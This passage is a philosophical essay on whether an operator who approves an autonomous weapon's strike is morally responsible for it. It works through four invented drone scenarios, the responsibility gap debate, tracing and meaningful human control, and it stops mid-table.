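# Is a human who merely approves an autonomous weapon's action morally responsible for it?

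## What approving an attack involves, and when a person is morally responsible

In some weapon systems, an operator looks at a target that software has chosen and decides whether the weapon may attack it. Governments often point to this operator when critics object to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, quotes British policy, which presents human control as "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority, and of accountability". By contrast, Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human to approve each attack, although American officials and commentators often say it does.

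If a person approves an autonomous weapon's attack and the weapon kills people it should not have killed, is that person morally to blame, or was their approval only a formality for the record? Here, "approver" means anyone who must consent to a weapon system's attack before it happens, or who has the chance to veto it.

### Four versions of one attack

Suppose an armed drone is flying over a contested district. Its software classifies a lorry beside a farm as a mobile rocket launcher, but the lorry is carrying irrigation pipes. The attack kills the driver and two farm workers. This case and the four versions of it that follow are invented.

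In version A, the operator has several minutes to decide. The operator has the software's label, live video from a second aircraft, and a report from a patrol that passed the farm that morning. A careful look at the video would show that the supposed launch tubes are pipes. The operator can reject the target or ask for more time, but approves the attack.

In version B the operator has twenty seconds to decide. The screen shows the words "rocket launcher", a confidence score of 94 per cent and two buttons. With no picture and nobody to call, the operator approves the attack.

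In version C, the drone attacks by itself unless someone stops it. The operator has watched the screen for hours without needing to stop anything. When the software selects the lorry as its target, a warning appears and the operator has a few seconds to veto the attack, but does nothing.

In version D, before the drone takes off, an officer signs an authorisation that specifies the district, the hours and the kind of target. After that, the officer has no further part and could not call the drone back. The lorry reaches the farm an hour after the officer signs.

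The short approval times in B and C also occur in practice. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies each target in the brief time before it fires. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator, who said that the human "just presses the button that gives the authorization" and that the job comes close to the limit of how fast people can react. Because C-RAM aims at projectiles, hastily approving a shot puts fewer people at risk than hastily approving an attack on a vehicle, but the approver's task is similar.

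### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually classify these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds, selects and attacks a target. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human input. Leveringhaus (2022) makes the same distinctions in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* and adds that even an out-of-the-loop weapon depends on people, because someone has to program its mission. By these definitions, the operators in A and B are in the loop, the operator in C is on it, and the officer in D is out of it.

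A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. If the software in versions A and B had no missile and instead sent the lorry's position to an artillery crew, it would be a decision support system. The approver would still see the same screen and have the same time to decide.

A and B share a label although their operators do very different things, which is the simplest reason not to infer much from it. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that the loop terms set no threshold for the quality of human involvement: a person counts as in or on the loop whether or not they are paying attention. "In the loop" also covers a person imagined by the campaign group Article 36, which he cites, who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else.

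DiNapoli also objects that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the officer in version D is outside the loop if it covers only the drone's flight, but the officer's signature is a step in the loop if it covers the whole operation, from planning to strike. DiNapoli's own sources disagree about where to draw it. James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop in some manner, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, whereas Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

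The same hardware can also fit different labels. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. Orders and settings could therefore move the same drone between version C and version A or B. According to *Principles into Practice*, the degree of human involvement can also change during an operation.

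It can also be unclear what an approver has approved. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it attacks individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones would have to search for them one by one. Somebody approved an attack on the formation, but it is much less clear that they approved an attack on whichever tank a drone then finds.

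Finer scales help somewhat. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, writing as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, distinguished five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto.
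5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworked the fourth level as supervision by a human who can override the system and abort the attack, with no mention of a time limit. Version C fits Sharkey's wording better, and version D belongs at level 5. Versions A and B both fall at level 3, but they differ on the conditions for adequate control that Sharkey gives elsewhere in his paper. These include full awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack, and enough time to deliberate on what the target is and whom the attack might hurt. Sharkey rejects level 3 because he thinks people tend to accept whatever target a computer proposes, which is a psychological claim that experiments can test. DiNapoli would replace the loop terms with "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires human control to be substantial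 enough to ground responsibility.

### The conditions of moral responsibility

A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Causing the outcome is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful whether they are to blame for it. Philosophers usually also require control and knowledge. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, apply these two conditions to weapons. They hold that people are responsible for a decision only insofar as they made it freely and knowingly, where "knowingly" includes what they could reasonably have been expected to know.

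Moral responsibility can also be divided into four conditions: the agent intended the effect, the agent's decision caused it, the agent understood the consequences and their moral weight, and the agent had some freedom to choose. No approver in the four versions intends to kill farm workers. They intend at most to destroy a rocket launcher, and intending one thing does not mean intending everything that follows from it. If the first condition is read literally, the operator in version A is not responsible, however carelessly that operator looked at the video. Since people ordinarily blame the careless, it seems better to require only that the approver meant to approve, and to use the other three conditions to decide whether the approver is responsible.

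**Causal contribution.** In A and B, the operator presses a button and a missile is launched. Under Carolina Sartorio's principle of derivative responsibility, which fits these cases, a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided they meet the relevant conditions of knowledge. Version C is harder because the operator does nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether an omission can cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one can avoid this dispute by asking whether the outcome would have occurred if the person had acted. If the veto in C works, using it would have prevented the attack.

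An approver may also be one of many people whose consent was needed, or may know that a colleague would have approved the target anyway. Christopher Kutz raised this kind of problem with the bombing of Dresden, which involved far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly claim to have made no difference. Kutz judged the pilots by their intentions in taking part, rather than by how much each contributed to the destruction. Others argue that a person's causal contribution is important, and can matter even when it does not decide the outcome.

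**Control** requires that the person could have brought about or prevented the outcome by their own choice. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that responsibility needs such an alternative. In his example, Jones decides on an action for his own reasons, while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible for what he did. Critics have doubted whether the story removes every alternative, but it persuaded many philosophers to look at how an action actually came about.

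John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the most influential account of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the action comes from a mental process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. The person must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, even if they miss some good ones, so that someone who would stop for one reason would also stop for a stronger one. Some of the reasons they recognise must be moral. A hypnotised person lacks guidance control because they would behave the same way whatever reasons there were.

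The test for an approver is what would have happened if the situation had been different. Suppose children had been climbing on the lorry. In version A, an attentive operator would have seen them and rejected the target. An operator who habitually presses "approve" at every prompt would not have, and it is doubtful whether such a habit still responds to reasons. In version B, the operator may be ready to stop for a good reason, but the display cannot show one. This could be called a lack of control or a lack of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza keep the two conditions separate, while Alfred Mele, Neil Levy and others treat knowledge as a component of control. In version D, the officer has guidance control over the signature but no control of any kind once the drone is in the air.

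**Knowledge.** *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a switch on a wall. The switch starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming John, one might want him to have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what would result, and that he could have done something else. If he thought it was a light switch, he was not aware of what he was doing. The operator in version B resembles him in one respect, because they know they are approving an attack but wrongly believe the target is a rocket launcher.

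Philosophers disagree about how much of a consequence a person must foresee to be responsible for it. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require the person to believe that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might result. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a more general belief is enough, such as that somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a good deal in version D, where the officer could not have foreseen this lorry at this farm, but could well have foreseen that the drone might at some point mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Philosophers usually frame the requirement as reasonable foreseeability, which depends on what the person was in a position to expect, even if they never thought of it.

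Ignorance excuses a person only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for a choice that leaves a person ignorant later, such as John's throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. An approver might have skipped the briefing in which engineers explained that the classifier confuses pipes with launch tubes. Blaming the approver for the later attack on the basis of that earlier choice is called tracing. Tracing applies to a lack of control as well as a lack of knowledge. A person can be to blame for an act done without either if they had both when they made the choice that led to it.

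In 1997 Zimmerman set out a well-known problem with tracing. If blame for the attack depends on blame for skipping the briefing, then the approver must have known at the time that skipping it was wrong. If they did not know, that ignorance must be traced to a still earlier choice, made in full awareness. Often no such choice can be found, and then nobody is to blame for anything in the chain. Those who find this intolerable reply that the person needed only the capacity to realise what they were doing, not actual awareness. "Should have known" means something different on the two views, and it covers far fewer approvers on Zimmerman's.

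**Freedom from coercion.** Moritz Schlick's example of compulsion was a gun pointed at a man's head. An approver is typically a soldier under orders, which is milder pressure and usually leaves some room to refuse. There can be less room than the "approve" and "reject" buttons suggest. If a superior demands an explanation for every rejected target and for no approved one, the operator still has a choice, but refusing is harder than approving. How much this lessens the operator's blame is a matter of degree.

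### Liability, duty and having to give an account

The word "responsible" has several other uses, and an approver can be responsible in any of them without being blameworthy.

Legal liability is different from moral responsibility. A person can do something blameworthy that breaks no law, and a court or a government can make someone pay for a harm that they neither intended nor could have prevented. Leveringhaus recalls the case of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and shot civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. The payment did not imply that the officials who made it had done the shooting or wanted it.

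Responsibility can also mean a duty that comes with a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawyer, who has a responsibility to a client before doing anything well or badly. The US Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Leveringhaus calls this sort of responsibility forward-looking, since it concerns what a person is to supervise or look after from now on, and contrasts it with the backward-looking question of who is to blame for an event. Blame often rests on a neglected duty, but an approver may do everything the role requires and still approve an attack that ends in disaster.

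In all four versions of the attack on the lorry, the operator would also have a duty to give an account. An inquiry could summon them and ask what they saw and why they acted as they did, and their answer might clear them. Officials often use "accountable" to mean that a person must report and explain, but many philosophers, following Gary Watson, use "accountability" for the practice of making moral demands on people and treating them worse when they fail to comply. Watson thought that because this treatment can do harm, it raises questions of fairness that merely describing someone's conduct does not.

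Some philosophers tie blame less closely to desert. Schlick and J. J. C. Smart held that the point of blaming people is to influence how they and others behave in future. On this view, if the prospect of blame makes approvers more careful, there might be a good case for naming the approver in advance as the person to blame, whatever they can see or do. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is directed at the particular person who did wrong, and that a theory based on useful effects leaves that person out. In unusual cases, such a theory could even justify blaming someone known to be innocent. The conditions of control and knowledge belong to the backward-looking understanding of blame, which is also what people have in mind when they ask whether an approver is really responsible or only nominally so.

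### Two senses of delegating responsibility

These distinctions matter when people speak of "delegating responsibility" in war, because the phrase has two senses. In one sense, a person hands over a task along with its duties. A ship's captain who goes to bed delegates the watch to another officer, who then has the duty to look out for other vessels. The captain keeps some duties, such as choosing a competent officer. Armed forces could not function without this kind of delegation. A commander can likewise appoint an operator to check the targets that software proposes, and checking them then becomes the operator's duty.

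In the other sense, transferring responsibility means transferring blameworthiness. If the watch officer falls asleep and the ship runs aground, the officer is to blame because they had a duty, were able to carry it out, knew what was at stake and failed. The captain's order did not make them blameworthy. If the officer had instead been locked in a cabin without windows, the duty might still be theirs on the roster, but there would be no basis for blaming them.

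With an autonomous weapon, people have handed the task of recognising a rocket launcher to software, which has no duties and which hardly anyone regards as a proper object of blame. If the people involved cannot fairly be blamed either, the result is a "responsibility gap", meaning that a machine has caused a wrongful harm for which no person is blameworthy. Appointing an approver is supposed to prevent this. The appointment certainly creates a duty and gives the inquiry someone to name. It is much more contentious whether the approver in version B, who has twenty seconds and a confidence score, therefore deserves the blame for three deaths.

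## Philosophical arguments over whether approval makes the operator responsible

### The responsibility gap argument

The responsibility gap argument first concerned machines that act without an approver. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. By his definition, the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Calderonio, 2025, *The Start Button Problem*).

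Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) restates his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes. Sparrow asked who should be tried when there is no pilot, and objected to every candidate. The designers built the aircraft to learn from experience and to act in ways they had not scripted. The commander sent it out, but is like an officer whose subordinate has disobeyed. The aircraft itself cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow thought that a future machine that could suffer would probably be a moral agent itself, and that sending it to war in place of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

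In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is to blame for a death only if they had control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, what might result.
2. An autonomous weapon that learns selects its targets in ways that its designers and its commander can neither predict nor control.
3. So neither the designers nor the commander are to blame when it selects a wrong target.
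4. The weapon is not to blame, because it is not a fitting object of blame or punishment.
5. Nobody else is a better candidate.
6. So nobody is to blame for the death.
7. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that will regularly kill people wrongfully and leave nobody responsible.
8. So it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons of this kind.

Matthias's problem is complete at step 6. Sparrow adds the last two steps, which turn it into a case against using the weapons.

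*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) surveys the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It explains that people who believe in a responsibility gap are referring only to the moral responsibility of individual users, after the event, for what the weapon did. If a programmer deliberately makes a weapon attack civilians, there is no gap, because the programmer is to blame. The hard cases arise when a weapon does harm although no human acted maliciously or carelessly.

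Sparrow did not direct the argument at weapons with a human in the loop. According to Royakkers and Olsthoorn, he thought human approval was essential to avoiding the problem.

### How the gap returns when a human approves

Step 2 can also be true of an approver. If the approver cannot understand why the software selected a target, and cannot make the outcome depend on whether the selection was right, then by step 1 the approver is not to blame for a mistaken attack. Adding such a person does not close the gap. It may make blame harder to place, because the commander can now say that the decision was the approver's.

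One might reply that any approver can affect the outcome by pressing "reject". This is true of the operator in version B, who can stop any missile from leaving the drone. But the operator has no means of stopping the mistaken attacks while letting the others go ahead, because the screen can show "rocket launcher" for both a launcher and a load of pipes. Blame for killing the driver and the farm workers seems to require some ability to tell mistaken attacks from correct ones, unless the operator ought to have rejected every target that came with so little evidence.

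Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, conclude from such cases that being in the loop is not enough for control. A person may influence one part of a causal chain but not a morally more important part, or may have too little information or too few options. Even someone who makes a substantial contribution may lack the psychological capacity to respond in the circumstances, or may be unable to appreciate what the system can really do.

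Royakkers and Olsthoorn reach a similar conclusion about operators, but unlike Sparrow, they think a commanding officer is normally responsible even for what a learning robot does. Some engineers have proposed showing drone operators abstract images instead of live video to spare them stress. Royakkers and Olsthoorn fear that operators who see only such images will not be fully aware of the consequences. They also discuss software, such as Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", that would warn operators when an attack appeared to break the law of war. Operators might rely on it too much, or treat it as what Mary Cummings called a "moral buffer" between themselves and their actions. If operators only monitor the system, they argue, it is no longer reasonable to hold them responsible, because "it would not really be the operator taking the decisions".

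This last step is too quick. People who act on advice often still make the decision themselves, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug on the basis of a laboratory report. Leaving the decision to the software excuses the operator only if they had no reasonable alternative. The operator in version A has several minutes, live video and a patrol report, so if they let the software decide, they have neglected their task and can be blamed for it. The argument fits version B much better, because the army designed the job so that the operator can do hardly anything else.

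In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz questions whether an autonomous weapon is a tool. People usually assume that whoever uses a tool directs it and so remains responsible. Schwarz borrows Katherine Hayles's term "cognitive assemblage" for an arrangement in which people and machines continually affect each other's decisions. She argues that the operator in such an arrangement faces cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits that leave little room for moral agency.

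In most of the systems she considers, software evaluates sensor data and suggests a target within seconds, and the operator can accept the suggestion with a mouse click. The US Army intended its ATLAS programme to let ground vehicles find, identify and attack targets three times faster than soldiers could by hand, with software that gave the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. With neural networks such as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, people can specify the result they want without being able to follow how the program reaches it. The interface then bridges the gap between how the machine works and what the user understands, and the faster and more complex the machine's processes are, the more the interface directs what the user focuses on.

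These limits do not all excuse the operator equally. Being unable to explain how a network arrived at its label matters little if the operator has other evidence. A soldier cannot explain how a comrade's visual system recognises a tank either, but can look for themselves. The operator in version A could see the pipes without knowing anything about neural networks. Opacity matters in version B because the label is the only evidence. Lack of time matters most when evidence exists but the operator has no time to examine it. Schwarz claims that working with such systems changes how people reason, even when they have time and evidence. If true, this would weaken the case for holding the operator responsible in version A as well, but this psychological claim needs evidence from people who use the systems.

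### Whether choosing to press the button is enough

Calderonio thinks the gap argument leaves out the choice to switch the machine on. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a start button. Normally the robots build the car as designed, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. One day a part is missing, so the robots adapt other parts to replace it and produce a working car that differs from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots have acted in their own right, since they can neither start themselves nor refuse to start. He calls the decision to press the button the last relevant will behind whatever follows.

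Returning to Sparrow's commander, Calderonio argues that the commander is open to blame. The commander could have left the weapon switched off, which in his view satisfies the control condition. The commander also knew that the weapon would operate by itself and might make mistakes, so a mistake was foreseeable even if nobody could have said which one.

In versions A and B, the operator makes the last human decision before the missile leaves the drone, so the same reasoning appears to make the operator responsible in both. But that reasoning requires only a very limited kind of control. The person who fuelled the drone could also have kept it on the ground, and few people would blame them for the deaths. If being able to withhold something the attack needed were sufficient for responsibility, nearly everyone involved would be responsible. Calderonio himself writes of his second factory case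 that putting the whole responsibility on the person who pressed the button "may be too much" when the behaviour was unforeseeable and uncontrollable. He claims to narrow the gap without entirely closing it.

His point about foreseeability is stronger. The operator in version B nearly meets even the strict requirement of Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas that a person foresee the exact kind of event that occurs. A confidence score of 94 per cent is a warning that the vehicle may not be a rocket launcher, and the vehicle was in fact misidentified.

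Another problem is that the start-button argument fits version D, which has no approver, better than version C, which has one. The officer's signature starts the process in version D, while in version C the operator presses nothing and whoever launched the drone started it. For versions A and B, the argument does show that the operator made a choice that needs justifying, which was to let a fallible system kill on the evidence available. Whether the choice was justified depends on how good that evidence was and what the operator could have done to improve it.

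### The duty to find out

Alex Leveringhaus argues in a 2016 book, which Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote, that an operator who was not aware of what was morally at stake still had to take "adequate steps to attain the morally relevant facts" about the risks of automation. Someone who deploys and relies on a technology that endangers innocent people can be negligent if they haven't taken those steps.

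Leveringhaus's argument clearly applies to the operator in version A, because the facts were on the screen, the operator had time to look, and nobody prevented it. In version B the operator had nothing to consult during the twenty seconds, but could have asked before the shift how often the software is wrong, which objects it confuses, and what happens to a target after a rejection. If the answers were available and the operator never asked, the argument applies to version B too.

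It may also apply within the twenty seconds. The operator does not have to approve merely because there is no time to check. If the drone can stay overhead and look again, rejecting the target does little harm, and approving it based on two words and a number looks negligent. If the vehicle might be about to fire rockets at a town, rejecting it could lead to more deaths than approving it. An operator who does not know which situation they are in has a good reason to ask for more information, but in version B there is nobody to ask.

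The operator's negligence must also have made a difference to whether the deaths occurred. Suppose the operator never asked about the software's errors, but the manufacturer had concealed them and would have answered any question with reassurance. The operator is at fault for not asking, but the deaths need not be treated as a result of that failure, since asking would not have saved the farm workers.

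### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Even an operator who could do very little at the console may be to blame through tracing, which assigns blame to an earlier choice that led to the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the standard example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash but chose to drink knowing they would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, blame would trace back to that person instead.

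They also describe a case closer to an approver's. Airliners carry systems that swerve to avoid a collision. Pilots can override these systems but are supposed to defer to them in a split-second emergency. Jeroen van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do, or to have somebody else check it. If a pilot neglects this duty and the equipment later leaves no way to avoid a collision, the pilot is responsible for the collision because of that neglect. But pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and one of them may be to blame if the pilot checked everything a pilot can check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult.

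Suppose that version B happens twice, with the same screen, the same twenty seconds and the same lorry. In the first case, the operator is a conscript whom the army trained for a week and assigned to the console. In the second, the operator is an officer who saw the system at a demonstration, asked for it, accepted the twenty-second limit because it would let her unit deal with more targets, and took a shift herself.

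At the moment of approval they know equally little. The conscript made hardly any earlier choices to which the deaths could be traced. He did not choose the army, the console or the time limit. He could have questioned his instructor, as van den Hoven's duty would require, but if the instructor called the software reliable, he could have done little to test the claim. He could also have refused to serve at the console, but he might have gone to prison for it, and a threat of that kind reduces blame. He would be more blameworthy if he had seen the software mislabel farm vehicles on earlier shifts and kept approving, because he would have known of the problem in time to report it.

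Two other arguments bear on the conscript's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's discussion of a case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if Jim refuses. Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. The conscript resembles Jim in that somebody else arranged his options, although "reject" is usually a much better alternative than Jim had. Simpson and Müller mention the more radical possibility that armies have a moral division of labour, under which soldiers low in the chain of command are justified, not merely excused, in following some unjust orders. They call this controversial, and their own argument does not depend on it.

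When the officer made her earlier choices, she had time, could question the manufacturer, and was not under threat. If she knew that the screen showed no picture and that the software confused pipes with launch tubes, blame for the attack traces to her decision to bring the system into service despite these flaws. If she had read careful test reports stating that the software never made this mistake, her ignorance was not her fault, and one would have to consider whether whoever wrote the reports was to blame.

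Zimmerman's objection to tracing makes even the officer's case uncertain, because he would blame her only if she knew she was doing wrong when she asked for the system. If she sincerely believed it would save civilian lives, she did not know this. Others would still blame her if she could have realised the danger. On either view, the difference between the conscript and the officer lies entirely in what happened before they sat down, since their approvals were identical.

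### Responsibility for the limits on a weapon

Tracing responsibility often leads from the operator to the people who decided how the weapon would operate. Wood (2026) argues that these people can keep control of a weapon even when nobody can intervene once it is in use. They can restrict the area, the hours and the kinds of target, or give the weapon less range and fewer munitions. Wood draws on Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, control over the rules is what matters. He points out that an operator who must press a button before a weapon fires may still lack the understanding of the situation or the machine that real control requires.

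He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A deployer who knows this can keep it out of farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be driving but enemy tanks would still be operating. A soldier has to think the same way before throwing a grenade into a building, because a grenade cannot distinguish between the people inside.

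The officer in version D set limits of this kind. But if the software was known to mistake irrigation pipes for launch tubes, a district with farms was a poor choice. By Wood's reasoning, the officer could then be clearly responsible for the attack, despite having no button to press and no way to call the drone back. The operator in version B, who did press a button, may have had less control over whether farmers would die.

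Wood limits his argument to weapons that are deployed in good faith and do not continue to learn while in use. Matthias and Sparrow described machines that do continue to learn, so Wood does not refute their claim that nobody can predict a learning weapon, though he shows how much that claim does not cover. Royakkers and Olsthoorn, drawing on Marcus Schulzke, give a partial answer for learning weapons. Such a weapon may find new solutions to a problem, but its initial programming still restricts what it can do, so its behaviour is not random.

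Johannes Himmelreich disputes the same step of the gap argument in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues more generally that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Oimann observes that in ordinary hierarchies, giving subordinates some discretion weakens the causal link between an order and its result, but responsibility still passes up the chain of command. Sparrow had compared the weapon to a disobedient subordinate, for whose actions the commander is not responsible. The comparison fits the lorry case badly, because the drone did not depart from its mission. The army sent it to find rocket launchers, and it was bad at recognising them.

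Simpson and Müller also criticize Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are capable enough to act for reasons but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. They reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in and around Uganda. It is negligent to give someone a task they lack the competence for, even when the task itself is permissible. For example, an adult who hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent even if the learner can almost drive.

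All of these replies place responsibility on commanders, deployers or politicians. They weaken the claim that nobody is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, but they give no reason to blame an approver who joined the process at the end. If those other people are responsible, there is no responsibility gap even when the approver is blameless.

### Tracking, tracing and the whole system

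Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control, both of which apply to the people and machinery together. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control from one person's decisions to decisions made through software and devices.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Their test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have responded appropriately if circumstances had been different. If there had been children at the target, for example, the system should have detected them and changed its behaviour accordingly. A system with a good record can still fail this test. Researchers once trained a program to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but they found that it was relying on snow, which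 appeared in most of the wolf pictures it was trained on, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

The second is a tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that same person must be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition differs from tracing blame to an earlier choice.

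In version A, the video and the patrol report can show that the lorry is carrying pipes, and the operator has time to change the outcome in response. The equipment therefore makes tracking possible. But the operator is also part of the system, and tracking would fail if they approved out of habit. One mistaken approval does not show whether this operator does so, because the test covers a range of cases. If the operator knows that the software can be wrong and that the final check is theirs, they personally meet the tracing condition as well.

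Version B fails to track the reasons that would have saved the farm workers, because nothing on the screen could have revealed them. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons must count, and the result changes if we consider someone else's. A ruthless commander might want to destroy anything that looks like a launcher as fast as possible, regardless of the harm to farmers. Version B would serve that purpose well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control and is plainly culpable.

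The tracing condition could fail in version B in a way that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe for programmers and commanders. The engineers might know that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes but assume that the operator will catch the mistakes. The operator might know that an inquiry would hold them responsible but overestimate the software. No one person would then understand both the machine's limits and their own responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard as a responsibility gap. If the officer who set the twenty-second limit understood both, that officer would satisfy the condition and there would be no gap, because the condition requires one suitable person somewhere in the chain, who need not be the approver.

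Wood thinks the tracking condition demands too much. He imagines a thermostat that learns to keep his office at what feels to him like 72 degrees Fahrenheit. When he comes in wearing a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. The thermostat did not respond to the colleague's health, yet Wood had control of it and was at fault for forgetting to change the setting. This is a good objection to requiring that a device itself respond to every moral reason, but it does little to show that the operator in version B has control. Wood could have thought about his visitor when he set the thermostat that morning, while the operator neither chose the settings nor learned anything about the people at the farm.

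A refinement by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio helps to separate the two roles. They distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from more distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the close reasons and still fail to serve the plan. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents that carry out office tasks. An approver of weapon strikes sees one target at a time and can respond, at best, to reasons concerning that target. The officers who plan the operation are better placed to notice whether, as a whole, it is protecting the district's farmers.

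### Blame for a death and blame for a risk

Suppose that two operators in version B each approve a target with a score of 94 per cent. One target is a rocket launcher and the other is the lorry with the pipes. They had the same evidence and took the same risk. If people deserve blame for the risks they take, the two operators deserve the same amount, or none if the risk was reasonable. Yet only one approved an attack that killed three innocent people, and many would say that this operator must answer for their deaths.

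If the score is an accurate probability, about six in every hundred vehicles with that score are not launchers. Someone who approves attacks on a hundred such vehicles can expect about six to be mistaken, without knowing which. The operator therefore cannot claim to have been unaware of the risk, even though they did not know about the pipes.

Some opponents of the gap argument rely on responsibility for risk. Oimann reports that Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer think someone can always be held responsible, because some people always risked the harm or contributed to it in a small way. She objects that this changes the subject, because the gap concerns users' responsibility for a particular outcome. Showing that an engineer is responsible for a design does not show that anyone is responsible for particular deaths. Her objection is fair as a point about definitions, but it leaves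 open whether anything important is missing if everyone who took an unreasonable risk is blamed for taking it and nobody is blamed for the deaths themselves.

Simpson and Müller believe it can be acceptable for nobody to be to blame for a harm. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and conditions, which define its "tolerance level". If it collapses under those conditions, an engineer, an inspector or a user is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in three hundred years, perhaps nobody is, because a stronger bridge would have wasted resources needed elsewhere. They propose to treat weapons the same way. It might be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants, and nobody would then be to blame for the civilian's death.

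People who cross a bridge benefit from it and have accepted the risk, while the farm workers never agreed to the drone. Simpson and Müller consider this objection using figures for a population of 20 million, some of them from James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
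| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

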